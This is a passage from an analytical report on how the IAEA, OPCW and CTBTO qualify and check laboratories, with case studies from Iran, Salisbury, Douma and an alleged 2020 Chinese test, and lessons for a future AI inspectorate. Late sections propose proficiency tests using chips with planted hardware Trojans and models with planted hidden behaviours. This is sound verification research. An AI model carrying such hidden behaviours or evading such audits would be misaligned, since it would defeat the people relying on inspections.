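An average could hide that particle. If a cloth holds 1,000 particles of natural uranium and one of the same size with 70% uranium-235, the average is 0.79%, barely above the natural level. Measuring each particle separately makes the enriched one obvious.

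Enrichment also leaves behind depleted uranium, which has less uranium-235 than natural uranium. If the feed, product and waste contain shares x_F, x_P and x_W of uranium-235, each kilogram of product needs

(x_P − x_W) / (x_F − x_W)

kilograms of feed. To make one kilogram at 70% from natural uranium at 0.72%, with waste at 0.3%, a plant needs about 166 kilograms of feed and leaves 165 kilograms of depleted uranium. Highly enriched particles with no depleted uranium nearby therefore suggest that the enrichment took place somewhere else.

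Another isotope, uranium-236, forms when uranium is used in a reactor, so a raised level suggests that the enrichment plant used recycled uranium. Laboratories can also measure the decay products that have built up in a material to estimate when it was last purified. They are still developing this method for single uranium particles.

A state cannot easily clean away every trace of nuclear material. The instruments can detect less than a trillionth of a gram of uranium or plutonium, and the IAEA compares a nuclear plant to a kitchen, where a speck of dust always remains after cleaning.

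### From Iraq to 26 laboratories

The IAEA adopted the method after the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors searched Iraq's ruined nuclear sites. Traces of uranium and plutonium helped them work out the scale, timetable and likely purpose of a secret weapons programme, according to the IAEA Bulletin's *Key Tools for Nuclear Inspections* (2002). Earlier inspections had missed the programme, even though some of it took place at sites where Iraq had declared other work. National laboratories, including some in the United States, did important parts of the analysis. Seibersdorf analysed other samples, and Donohue and Zeisler (1992) recall that its staff had to adapt or develop methods for unfamiliar material such as pieces of buildings.

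The IAEA then built a clean laboratory at Seibersdorf, with filtered air and staff air showers to keep outside dust from contaminating the samples. Its head, David Donohue, told Reuters (2002) that the laboratory grew out of the Iraq inspections, which had shown that the IAEA needed a way to find activities a country was trying to hide. By early 1997 the IAEA had also certified specialised laboratories in four member states. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre in Karlsruhe was among the first to join the network for particle analysis.

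The IAEA's clean laboratory has used mass spectrometers to analyse particles since 1999. In 2022 the IAEA installed a new large spectrometer, which measures the isotopes in particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across. Wagman says the IAEA did this to keep its particle analysis at the highest level, and Donohue says it needed the clean laboratory to detect secret work. Neither mentions independence from member states. The IAEA did give that reason in 2004, when it asked to take its own samples in a third country during its investigation of Iran.

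In 2024 the network had 25 qualified laboratories in twelve states and at the European Commission. By mid-2025 it had 26, and the host states were Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, the Czech Republic, France, Germany, Hungary, Japan, South Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. It remains far smaller than ALMERA, the IAEA's network for measuring radioactivity in the environment.

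The list includes rival states, among them all five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers. Some of the laboratories are close to weapons work. The United Kingdom has two, one run by the national nuclear laboratory and the other at AWE Aldermaston (UKNNL, 2026). AWE designs and builds British nuclear warheads. A state that distrusts Britain might object to sending samples there, but people who know how to make weapons material are well placed to recognise it. The IAEA can use their skills without letting them choose the samples or draw the conclusion.

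The IAEA still depends heavily on these laboratories. According to Balsley and colleagues, who work for the agency, Seibersdorf can handle at most 20% of the environmental samples. The number of samples has risen from about 300 to 600 a year over a decade, while the network has barely grown. Because at least two laboratories analyse each sample, 600 samples require at least 1,200 detailed analyses. Processing a sample now takes a month longer on average than in 2019, mainly because the existing laboratories cannot analyse samples fast enough. The IAEA wants current members to add capacity and is looking for new members, but a new laboratory typically takes two to five years to qualify.

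Capacity to analyse 20% of the samples would be enough to check the network's work, though not to replace it. If the IAEA secretly reanalysed a random fifth of the samples, and each repeat reliably exposed a false result, a laboratory that falsified five results would have a 67% chance of being caught. The chance would rise to 89% for ten falsified results. An AI inspectorate might likewise get a lot of protection against false results from a modest laboratory of its own.

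Repeat tests would not expose an error shared by all the laboratories, such as one caused by calibrating their instruments with the same faulty material. The IAEA regularly compares laboratories to check their quality, but member states supply reference materials for this work. *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) lists 17 top-priority needs for which the IAEA wants outside support, including certified reference materials, better quality control for particle analysis, new instruments and more laboratories. The IAEA depends less on any one laboratory because it spreads the analysis among many states, but it still needs those states' money, equipment and materials.

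### Enriched particles in Iran

In June 2003 the IAEA told Iran that samples from a pilot enrichment plant at Natanz contained highly enriched uranium, which did not match Iran's declarations (IAEA, August 2003). Iran answered that the particles came from contaminated centrifuge parts it had bought abroad. It maintained that it had never used centrifuges to enrich uranium beyond 1.2%.

Iran had reason to expect that it would not be believed. In March 2003 it refused to let inspectors take samples at a Kalaye Electric Company workshop in Tehran, then moved equipment out and renovated part of the building to hide what it had done there. When inspectors took swipe samples in August, the laboratories still found highly enriched uranium. In October, Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges with uranium gas at the workshop, after earlier denying it.

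Laboratory results also forced Iran to correct its account of some imported depleted uranium, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (November 2004). Iran had reported in 1998 that the uranium was lost in processing. After the IAEA found signs of a uranium compound in waste at a Tehran laboratory, Iran admitted using the supposedly lost uranium in secret conversion experiments.

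By then, inspectors had taken about 300 environmental samples at places where Iran had made, handled or stored centrifuge parts. The table compares the main results with Iran's explanation.

| What the laboratories found | How well it fits contamination from imported parts |
|---|---|
| Particles of about 54% uranium-235 on imported parts, and some at Natanz before the plant began operating | Well, since the plant could not have produced them |
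| Enrichment up to about 70% on imported parts and at the workshop, with practically no depleted uranium | Well, since enrichment on the spot should have left depleted uranium |
| Raised uranium-236 in many particles, and also in results from a possible country of origin, but at a different level | Partly |
| Mostly low-enriched uranium on parts made in Iran, but both low- and highly enriched uranium on imported parts | Poorly, unless the Iranian parts picked up uranium in some other way, such as from shared testing equipment |
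| Particles of about 36% uranium-235, mainly in one room of the workshop | Poorly, since imported parts had also been in other places |

The IAEA had raised the last two problems in its September 2004 report of the same title. In November it concluded that the evidence tended "on balance" to support Iran's statement about the origin of much of the contamination. It was still investigating whether Iran had secretly enriched uranium, imported undeclared uranium or bought contaminated equipment from another source.

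To narrow down the source of the highly enriched particles, the IAEA needed uranium from the country that had supplied most of the parts. Its reports did not name the country, but diplomats told the Los Angeles Times that inspectors were confident the parts came from Pakistan, through the smuggling network of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan. Pakistan had refused to provide uranium for comparison, according to the newspaper's article *Gaps Seen in Iran's Nuclear Disclosure*. The supplying state did give the IAEA some of its own results, which suggested that not all of the particles had come from there. The IAEA asked to sample centrifuges and parts in that country "so that the Agency may independently analyse the samples".

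Pakistan flew centrifuge parts and uranium samples to Vienna in May 2005, an IAEA spokesman confirmed in Arms Control Wonk's *IAEA Receives Pakistani Centrifuge Components, Uranium Samples* (2005). Pakistani officials came in August to go over the agency's conclusions. According to a Western diplomat cited by Dawn, the IAEA had found that the highly enriched uranium appeared to come from Pakistan. ElBaradei was more cautious in his *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the Board of Governors*, saying that the results tended, on balance, to support a foreign origin for most of the highly enriched uranium.

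This did not cover all the particles. In the November 2005 report in the same series, the IAEA was still trying to trace the low-enriched ones and some of the highly enriched ones. It had also taken swipes at a place in another country where Iran said the smugglers had stored the parts in the mid-1990s. The laboratories found no trace of nuclear material there. This result didn't support Iran's account, but it did little to disprove it, since well-packed parts might have left no dust. The IAEA acknowledged that it was difficult to reach a definitive conclusion about all of the contamination and turned more to purchase records and interviews.

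Laboratory work showed that Iran's declarations were incomplete and that Iran probably had not secretly produced most of the highly enriched uranium found there. It could not rule out secret enrichment elsewhere or show what the programme was for. More laboratories would probably have made little difference, because the IAEA could already measure the particles well. It lacked uranium of known origin to compare them with, which only Pakistan could supply. Pakistan also had an interest in the outcome, and if it chose which parts to send, it could have held back the most embarrassing ones.

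The IAEA has had similar difficulty since. It found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared sites in Iran after visits in 2019 and 2020, and in 2025 it was still seeking explanations. The IAEA (2026) reports that it stopped all field verification in Iran in February 2026. Having more laboratories in the network does not help when nobody can collect swipe samples at a site.

### What would play the part of uranium?

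*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) is the most detailed comparison of the IAEA's methods with the needs of AI governance. For each of 24 tools that the agency uses to evaluate states, Krawec assesses how technically difficult an AI version would be, whether it would need international cooperation, who would want it and how soon it could start.

Krawec discusses three tools at length. The highest rating goes to the IAEA's database of public information, which collects news, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day for analysts to review. Independent researchers could build a version for AI without anyone's permission. Voluntary reporting gets a medium rating, because AI developers already publish some information about their models but would have to agree to publish more. Inventories get a low rating. The IAEA requires states to list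 all the nuclear material at a facility, and an AI version would be a confidential list of the chips and other equipment in a data centre. Krawec thinks such a list would require an international body with the power to demand it.

These ratings apply to a world without an AI agreement. If states had agreed on the limit in the example rule and created an inspectorate, the main obstacle to inventories would be gone, and inventories would probably be more useful than public information. Krawec also argues that the IAEA's system works because analysts compare information from states, inspections and other sources. That lesson applies well to AI, but none of the three tools involves looking inside a chip or a model. To do that, an inspectorate would need an equivalent of the swipe sample.

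Swipe analysis works partly because of the properties of uranium, and chips and models share only some of them.

| What helps the IAEA | Uranium | Chips | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A signature that is hard to change | Mix of isotopes | Layout and manufacturing style, though some Trojans alter neither | A hash identifies the file but does not show how the developer trained it |
| A shared reference | Natural uranium and certified materials | The design, which the maker holds | No agreed example of a safe model |
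| Enough for several laboratories | Many particles on one cloth | Other chips of the same type, which may not be identical | Exact copies, if the owner allows them |
| Hidden origin | A new label | Difficult, because the design reveals the maker | Difficult, because the answers may reveal the developer |
| Traces that survive cleaning | Usually some dust | Few, if the owner removes the chips | Possibly none, if the owner deletes every copy |

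The shared reference is probably the hardest part of the IAEA's system to replace when inspecting chips. Natural uranium has almost the same composition everywhere, and no state sets that composition, but a chip's reference design comes from its maker, which may be the party under suspicion. Even the IAEA had trouble in the Iran case, when the reference it needed belonged to one state.

Chips are most comparable to uranium when inspectors want to trace their origin, as TechInsights showed with Huawei's processors. An inspectorate could build its own reference collection by buying chips on the open market. This would help much more with tracing smuggled or undeclared chips than with finding Trojans.

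To test laboratories on hardware Trojans, the inspectorate could alter chip layouts in known ways, as Puschner and colleagues did, and see whether each laboratory finds the changes. It could test interpretability work in the same way, using models with planted behaviours like those in *AuditBench*. These tests would show whether a laboratory can find the kinds of problem the organisers thought of, but not that an unknown chip or model is free of other kinds.

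Inspectors can tell how far uranium has been enriched from the share of uranium-235 in a particle, but they have no good equivalent for checking the training limit, because a model's finished weights do not record how many operations went into them. The nearest substitute might be for developers to give inspectors fingerprints of checkpoints during training. Inspectors could later rerun a few randomly chosen stages between checkpoints and see whether the results match. This could confirm declared training, but it would miss a secret run, because the developer would not submit fingerprints for it.

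The inspectorate would also need a different way to hide a sample's origin. A laboratory could tell a Huawei chip from an Nvidia one even without a label, but it could be kept from knowing which of several Nvidia chips came from the data centre under suspicion. Suppose the inspectorate removed the serial numbers and sent one chip from the data centre with nine of the same type that it had bought elsewhere. A laboratory that wanted to falsely report a Trojan in the suspect chip would have a 90% chance of picking the wrong one. This would require ten teardowns instead of one.

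Reference materials for AI would also go out of date much sooner than nuclear ones. Uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years, so a well-kept uranium standard from the 1990s is still useful. New generations of AI chips appear every year or two, and new models every few months. Laboratories take two to five years to qualify for the IAEA's network. If a chip laboratory took as long, data centres might already be replacing the chips it had trained on by the time it qualified. An AI inspectorate would have to admit laboratories faster and retest them whenever a new generation of chips arrived.

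## How do chemical weapons inspectors choose laboratories and settle disputed results?

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention and has much the same problem as the IAEA. Only a few of the convention's 193 member states can identify traces of a nerve agent in a soil sample. The OPCW also relies on a network of national laboratories, but it admits them through a test open to any member state's laboratory and publishes the grades.

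### Three good grades in a row

A laboratory that may analyse real samples for the OPCW is called a designated laboratory. According to the OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026), a laboratory must meet three conditions to become one. An accreditation body must certify that the laboratory meets an international quality standard for analysing chemical warfare agents. The laboratory must also have taken at least three of the last five proficiency tests, in which it analyses material whose content the organiser knows. Its last three grades must be three A's, or two A's and a B.

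The test that ran from October 2025 to March 2026 covered environmental samples, such as soil and water. According to the OPCW (2026), the organisers had added seven chemicals, including breakdown products of mustard gas (thiodiglycol) and the nerve agent soman. Laboratories do not know which chemicals to look for, and the treaty covers an almost unlimited number. They must report their results within 15 days of opening the samples. In WiredGov's *A quarter century of chemical weapons prevention*, a scientist at Britain's defence laboratory describes this as a stressful time of long hours and weekend work.

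A laboratory earned an A for finding all seven chemicals, a B for six, a C for four or five, and a D for three or fewer. A chemical counted only if the laboratory supplied enough data to prove it was there. Hungary's laboratory reported all seven but got a D because it didn't supply enough data for any of them. Proof matters because an OPCW finding has to persuade governments that would prefer not to believe it. Laboratories use several types of spectrometry together to identify a chemical reliably, as Atas explains in a presentation on the analysis of banned chemicals.

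The OPCW runs a separate test for biomedical samples, such as blood and urine. In 2025 a Moroccan laboratory received an F on this test because it missed all four planted chemicals and reported two that were not there (OPCW, 2025). A designated biomedical laboratory is temporarily suspended if it receives a C, a D or two B's in a row. The OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Biomedical Samples* (2024) does not list false positives among the grounds for temporary suspension, apparently because they carry a heavier penalty. A heavier penalty makes sense because a false positive in a real case could lead to a false accusation.

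A simple calculation gives an idea of how demanding the environmental test is. Suppose a laboratory has the same probability, q, of finding and properly documenting each of seven planted chemicals, and its results are independent. Its chance of an A is a = q⁷, and its chance of a B is b = 7q⁶(1 − q). Leaving false positives aside, the chance that three grades in a row are good enough is

a³ + 3a²b.

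| Success with each chemical (q) | Chance of an A | Chance of qualifying after three tests |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 21% | 6% |
| 90% | 48% | 36% |
| 95% | 70% | 72% |
| 99% | 93% | 98% |

A laboratory that gets nine out of ten chemicals right will therefore usually fail to qualify. Designated laboratories must also keep taking the test, normally at least once a year, and the OPCW does not send real samples to suspended laboratories. Four were under suspension in March 2026. Judging by the published grades, they were in India, Japan, Poland and Romania.

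For each test, one laboratory in the network prepares the samples and another helps to evaluate the results. The two often come from very different countries. For the 2026 biomedical test, the OPCW (2025) chose a British laboratory to prepare the samples and a Chinese one to help with the evaluation. Participants then have two weeks to comment on their grades. A laboratory could not mark down a rival without both the OPCW's staff and the rival seeing it.

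These tests measure a laboratory's ability but provide very little evidence of its honesty. Because a laboratory knows when it is being tested, a dishonest one could earn top grades and then lie about a real sample. Most designated laboratories belong to armed forces or defence ministries. One of Russia's two is part of the institute where, according to its former employee Vil Mirzayanov, Soviet chemists developed the Novichok nerve agents.

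### Who passes?

In March 2026, the OPCW had 29 designated laboratories for environmental samples in 24 states, about one member state in eight. The latest list for biomedical samples, from August 2024, has 18 laboratories in 14 states. That number may have grown since, because laboratories in several other countries, including Hungary and the Czech Republic, earned an A in 2025. The table groups both lists by OPCW region. The Western group includes the United States, Australia and Türkiye.

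| Regional group | Environmental laboratories (March 2026) | Biomedical laboratories (August 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 14 | 10 |
| Asia | 10 | 6 |
| Eastern Europe | 4 | 2 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 1 | 0 |
| Africa | 0 | 0 |

The environmental network is larger than in July 2019, when the OPCW (2019) counted 22 laboratories in 18 states. It also includes laboratories from several pairs of rival states, such as India and Pakistan, or the United States and Iran. A state that distrusts Western laboratories can point to Chinese, Russian and Iranian ones that passed the same test. But Africa still has no designated laboratory, although the convention has been in force since 1997 and more than 50 African states are members.

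Some African laboratories are getting close. In the 2025–26 environmental test, Nigeria and South Africa each earned a B, and each failed to get credit for one chemical because its data were insufficient. A Moroccan police laboratory, which had received the F in the biomedical test a few months earlier, took the environmental test as an ungraded trial and identified and documented all seven chemicals. Tanzania's laboratory also took the test as a trial and reported six chemicals, but it could not document any of them well enough.

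The OPCW's own laboratory organises the tests, prepares control samples and trains chemists. It is part of the Centre for Chemistry and Technology, which opened near The Hague in May 2023. In 2026 the centre began hosting a research fellowship for African states on analysing biological toxins, according to the OPCW's *Contribution to the Report of the Secretary-General to the 81st Session*. The centre also scheduled a two-week online course on proficiency testing. The OPCW advertises courses in analytical skills for African chemists in Pretoria and for Latin American chemists in Madrid.

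New laboratories can start with an easier entry test, and a twinning programme lets them exchange staff with experienced ones. But the OPCW's *Designated Laboratories* acknowledges that designation also takes specialised infrastructure and long-term investment, which a two-week course cannot provide. Protechnik Laboratories, the company that hosts the African course, is not designated.

### From a sealed container to two laboratories

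When OPCW inspectors take a sample, they seal the container and record everyone who handles it, so that nobody can swap the contents unnoticed. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets the inspected state keep a portion of each sample or take a duplicate, so it can run its own analysis if it later disputes the result. Samples analyzed off-site must be tested in at least two designated laboratories.

Each of these laboratories receives three containers without being told which is which, according to *Sample Proficiency Test exercise*, a document from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, one of the American members of the network. One container holds part of the real sample, another holds a blank of similar material without the chemicals of interest, and the third holds a control, to which the OPCW has added a known chemical.

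If a laboratory reports a nerve agent in the blank, the agent probably came from contamination in the laboratory's own equipment, and the OPCW has reason to doubt the laboratory's other results. A laboratory that misses the known chemical in the control might also have missed something in the real sample.

The unlabelled containers also give some protection against cheating. A laboratory that wanted to invent a finding but couldn't tell the containers apart would have only a one-in-three chance of choosing the real sample. This protection is weaker if the contents are easy to distinguish. A laboratory that finds a nerve agent in one container and a harmless-looking precursor in another can probably guess which is real, and could then leave the nerve agent out of its report. A second laboratory is the better safeguard against that, as long as the same government does not influence both.

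The OPCW compares the two sets of results and writes the report. It does not disclose which laboratories worked on each case, so governments have a harder time pressuring them.

### Salisbury and the Swiss result

On 4 March 2018 Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, collapsed in the English city of Salisbury along with his daughter Yulia. A police officer also fell ill. Britain's defence laboratory at Porton Down identified the poison as a Novichok. On 12 March Prime Minister Theresa May told Parliament that Russia was "highly likely" to be responsible. Russia denied responsibility and demanded access to the samples.

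Porton Down's chief executive, Gary Aitkenhead, said in early April that the laboratory had identified the substance but had not established where it was made. The government's case against Russia also relied on intelligence and on Russia's record of killing defectors.

Porton Down was a designated laboratory with a strong record, but it belonged to the British government, which was making the accusation, so Britain asked the OPCW to check the identification. OPCW inspectors went to Salisbury in March, collected their own environmental samples and obtained blood from all three patients. They also took portions of the samples British authorities had collected earlier, so that other designated laboratories could check Porton Down's work directly.

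The inspectors' own samples mattered because a laboratory can correctly analyse a faked sample. British police had controlled the sites for more than two weeks by then, so a sceptic could still claim that Britain had planted the poison. The blood samples made that claim much less plausible because they showed that the patients had been exposed to the poison.

On 12 April the OPCW announced that its laboratories had confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical, and that the chemical was very pure. The public summary did not name the chemical or its maker. The chemical's name appeared in the full report, which went to the member states.

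Two days later, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that the Spiez laboratory in Switzerland had found BZ and one of its precursors in the samples. BZ is an incapacitating agent that causes confusion and hallucinations. Lavrov said that Western armies had possessed BZ, while Russia and the Soviet Union had never made it, and he asked why the OPCW had left the BZ finding out of its report. According to Lavrov, Spiez had also found the Novichok agent A-234, but in a suspiciously high concentration for a substance that evaporates.

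The OPCW's director-general, Ahmet Üzümcü, answered on 18 April at a meeting of its Executive Council. He said the precursor, known as 3Q, had been in a control sample that the OPCW's own laboratory had prepared. Two designated laboratories had detected and reported it, as intended. They had found no chemical other than the nerve agent in the samples from Salisbury.

This explanation is convincing. It fits the OPCW's normal procedure, and two laboratories had found the same chemical in the control. Spiez had already said publicly that it had no doubt about Porton Down's identification of Novichok, and even Lavrov's account included the nerve agent. But the laboratory reports were confidential, so journalists and the public had to choose between the OPCW's account and Russia's.

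An inspectorate could make this kind of dispute easier to settle by writing a description of the control before sending out the containers. It could add random text to the description, so that nobody could guess the contents, and publish a cryptographic hash of the result. If a state later confused the control with the real sample, the inspectorate could release the full text, and anyone could check that it matched the hash. This would prove that the inspectorate had not invented its explanation afterwards, though not that it had labelled the containers correctly.

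The affair also showed how hard it is to keep the laboratories' names secret. On 13 April, the day before Lavrov spoke, the Netherlands expelled four Russian military intelligence officers it had caught trying to break into the OPCW's wireless network. Dutch officials later said the group had planned to travel on to Spiez.

In September 2018 the OPCW confirmed that the same agent had poisoned two people in nearby Amesbury, one of whom, Dawn Sturgess, had died. That month, British prosecutors charged two Russians over the Salisbury attack. The police had traced them mainly through camera footage and travel records, because laboratory results alone could not show who had brought the poison to Salisbury.

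Russian and British laboratories have since passed the same test on closely related poisons. The four chemicals planted in the 2025 biomedical test were the Novichok agents A-230 and A-232 and two of their breakdown products. Porton Down and both participating Russian laboratories identified all four. If the two governments disagree about another such case, neither will be able to attribute the disagreement to the other side's lack of skill.

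### Douma and the meaning of the evidence

On 7 April 2018 an attack killed dozens of people in Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus that Syrian government forces were besieging. The United States, Britain and France blamed the government and launched missile strikes a week later, before OPCW inspectors had reached the site. Syria and Russia said the government's opponents had staged the incident.

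In its interim report in July, the OPCW said that the designated laboratories had found no nerve agents but had found various organic compounds containing chlorine. In its final report of March 2019, it concluded that there were "reasonable grounds" to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon, and that the chemical was probably chlorine gas. Besides the laboratory results, the OPCW relied on interviews with witnesses, advice from toxicologists, and engineers' models of how two gas cylinders could have come to rest in the buildings where inspectors saw them.

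Two inspectors who had worked on the case dissented. Ian Henderson concluded in an engineering assessment, leaked in May 2019, that people had more probably placed the cylinders by hand than dropped them from an aircraft. The other inspector complained in an internal email, which WikiLeaks published that November, that a draft of the interim report overstated the chemical evidence. The inspector argued that the compounds were present at very low levels and could have come from other sources, such as household bleach. The inspector also objected that the draft left out doubts about whether the victims' symptoms fitted chlorine.

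The OPCW stood by its report. In February 2020 its director-general, Fernando Arias, said that the two inspectors did not have access to all the evidence and that much of the investigation took place after their involvement ended. Three outside engineering analyses had supported the view that the cylinders fell from above. In January 2023 a separate OPCW team, which identifies those responsible for attacks, found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinders, killing 43 people. Russia and the Syrian government rejected this finding. After that government fell in December 2024, medical workers from Douma said it had pressured them into denying that a chemical attack had happened.

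The evidence as a whole supports the OPCW's conclusion, but its critics had a fair complaint about the process. The public learned of the inspectors' disagreement only through leaks, which made an ordinary professional dispute look like a cover-up.

Sending the samples to more laboratories would not have ended the argument, because both sides accepted that the samples contained chlorinated compounds. They disagreed about how the compounds had got there and how the cylinders had arrived. An AI inspectorate could easily have a similar dispute. Ten laboratories might find the same undocumented circuit in a chip and still disagree about whether it is a backdoor or was left over from factory testing. Interpretability would probably cause even more arguments, because researchers have to guess what a feature represents. An inspectorate could reduce the damage by letting its dissenters attach their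 reasons to the report, so that governments read them there first.

### Could laboratories take the same test on chips and models?

The OPCW's system suggests how an AI inspectorate could admit laboratories. The following is an inference from the chemical tests and from the experiments on altered chip layouts and on models with planted behaviours.

For chips, the organisers could send every laboratory the same type of chip with a secretly altered layout file, as in the 2023 search by Puschner and colleagues. This would avoid paying a factory to make altered chips. Some laboratories should receive an unaltered file as a blank. The 2023 search found all ten changes on each of three chips and seven of ten on the fourth, a 28 nm chip. Under the OPCW's grading, it would have earned an A on each of the first three and a C on the fourth.

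False positives would be a bigger problem. The search produced 517 false alarms, and under a rule as strict as the OPCW's, a laboratory that reported even one of them as a real change could receive an F. The laboratory would therefore need to check each suspicious cell a second way, such as with a closer image, before reporting anything. This would slow the test, but a real accusation would require the same care.

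For models, the organisers could give each laboratory the weights of several models, some with planted behaviours and some without. Copies cost almost nothing, so a new laboratory could collect three grades within weeks. The organisers would need to train new models for each round, because laboratories would remember the old ones. As with Hungary's seven chemicals, a correct answer should count only if the laboratory can show how it reached it. Otherwise, a laboratory could score well by listing every behaviour the organisers might have planted.

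Tests may be a poorer guide to a laboratory's ability in AI than in chemistry. A-230 in a test sample is the same molecule as A-230 in a weapon, so a laboratory that can detect it in the sample can probably detect it in the weapon. But a planted Trojan is only an example of what an attacker might build, and a model that researchers have trained to hide something may work differently from one that learned to do so without such training.

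The organisers would also need to plant faults that are hard to find, and the states that know the most about hiding Trojans have a reason to keep their best methods secret. The OPCW's practice of pairing laboratories from different countries might help a little. If a Chinese laboratory prepared one round and an American one the next, each would have some incentive to embarrass the other with difficult faults.

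Such a test could be open to every state, but the OPCW's record suggests that open entry alone would not spread the ability to pass it very widely. A chip test would probably favour the few countries that already have the microscopes and experienced staff, at least for the newest chips. More states might be able to take part in a test on models, since equipment is less of an obstacle. If the inspectorate published each laboratory's grade by name, as the OPCW does, other governments could at least see which laboratories had found the planted faults and which had raised false alarms.

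## Do shared data and training let distrustful states check for themselves?

The IAEA and the OPCW mostly give their members conclusions that rest on the work of laboratories in other countries. Some organisations also give members all or part of the evidence and teach them how to analyse it. A government that distrusts the official finding can then try to reach its own, if it has the skill and the evidence is good enough.

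### Raw data from nearly 300 stations

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which 178 states have ratified, bans all nuclear explosions. It will enter into force only when 44 named states have all ratified it, and nine of them, including China and the United States, have not. The treaty's organisation, the CTBTO, has built most of its monitoring network anyway. By the end of 2025 it had certified 293 of a planned 321 stations, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Some stations record ground vibrations, underwater sound or very low-frequency sound in the air, and others collect radioactive particles and gases.

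The stations send their measurements to a data centre in Vienna in near real time. Software detects possible signals, groups those that could have come from the same event, and estimates the event's time, location and strength. Analysts then correct the results and issue a bulletin. Within hours of a suspected test, all members receive the location, magnitude, time and depth, according to the CTBTO's *International Data Centre*. They can also get the raw data and repeat the analysis. CTBTO members decide for themselves whether an event was a nuclear test, whereas the IAEA draws its own conclusion about whether a state has broken its agreement.

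This works well for large explosions. The CTBTO located North Korea's first nuclear test, in 2006, to an area of 880 square kilometres using detections from 22 stations. It located the much larger 2017 test to an area of 109 square kilometres using 189 stations, according to the CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025).

Members use the data very unevenly. In 2025 there were about 2,000 authorised users in 153 states, while 34 member states had no access and others made little use of theirs. An account costs a government almost nothing, but interpreting the data takes people who can tell an explosion from an earthquake. The CTBTO therefore encourages each member to set up a national data centre and supplies a software package, "NDC in a box". Since 1999 it has trained more than 12,700 technical staff and station operators.

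In 2022 the CTBTO began a programme for the states that were furthest behind. By the end of 2025, 17 states had set up or revived a data centre with its help, and 19 had received equipment. Somalia and Latvia were the latest to set up centres. The CTBTO is still studying how much the new centres use the data, so it is too early to say how many of these states could challenge an official analysis.

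Sharing software makes it easier to take part, but it can also spread mistakes. The CTBTO is basing its new analysis system partly on software that the United States donated, and experts from 25 national centres have tested the American tool for analysts. Raw data guard against shared errors because a sceptical state can analyse them with its own program.

### The alleged Chinese test of June 2020

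On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a senior US State Department official, accused China of a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He said China had used "decoupling" to hide its testing. Decoupling means setting off an explosion in a large underground cavity so that it shakes the surrounding rock less. China called the accusation groundless and said Washington wanted an excuse to resume its own tests (Liang 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*).

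The CTBTO (2026) replied the same day that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time. Eleven days later another US official, Christopher Yeaw, said the event had a magnitude of 2.75 and took place at 9:18 Greenwich Mean Time, and that he saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion, according to OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026). One of the CTBTO's own stations, PS23 in Kazakhstan, recorded the signal, according to Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026).

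The CTBTO (2026) then confirmed that it had recorded two very small events at 9:18, 12 seconds apart. Its network can identify nuclear explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. These events were far below that level, so the data alone could not show what had caused them. The two CTBTO statements are compatible, because a network can record a signal that it cannot identify. But anyone who read only the first statement might have thought that the stations had recorded nothing.

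Because the CTBTO shares its data, others could examine the American claim. NORSAR, the foundation that runs Norway's national data centre, found a small signal from the region. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions, so it tends to produce strong compressional waves, which squeeze and stretch the rock, and weaker shear waves, which move it from side to side. The signal had this pattern, but an earthquake can look similar from a single station, and NORSAR concluded that it could neither confirm nor refute the claim.

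Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, searched the CTBTO's data for 21 to 23 June with a more sensitive method. An ordinary detector compares the average strength of the signal over a short period with its average over a longer one, and reports an arrival when the ratio is high enough. Kitov instead used recordings of earlier events as templates. If x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on are the measurements in the template and y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on are those in an equally long stretch of new data, their similarity is

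C = Σxᵢyᵢ / √(Σxᵢ² · Σyᵢ²).

C is 1 if the two waves have exactly the same shape, whatever their size, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. A small event near the site of an earlier one can therefore stand out even when its signal is too weak for the ordinary detector.

The official bulletin listed one event in the area on those three days, and it was too strong to be the alleged test. Kitov's method found 30 candidates, 12 of them on 22 June. Twenty of the 30 fell in the same nine hours of the day, which suggests mining or other industry. No analyst had reviewed the candidates, and Kitov does not identify any of them as the alleged test. But if the region has this many small events, a weak signal on the day in question is not strong evidence of a nuclear explosion. A signal close to China's old test site at Lop Nur would still be more suspicious than one elsewhere, because the search covered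 an area roughly 750 kilometres across.

Setting off an explosion in an underground cavity to muffle it, known as decoupling, makes the uncertainty worse. A 2012 report by the US National Academies, which Liang cites, estimated that a cavity in hard rock could make an explosion look 20 to 40 times smaller, so a 400-tonne test would look like one of 10 to 20 tonnes. At a former test site, recordings of past explosions can serve as templates for detecting new ones, and might reveal blasts of only a few tonnes. States that kept good recordings of China's earlier tests therefore have an advantage over those that joined the network later.

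CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found that satellite images neither supported nor disproved the allegation. The CTBTO has a roster of about 240 people trained for on-site inspections, but the treaty allows these inspections only after it enters into force. China and the United States have both helped prevent that by not ratifying it.

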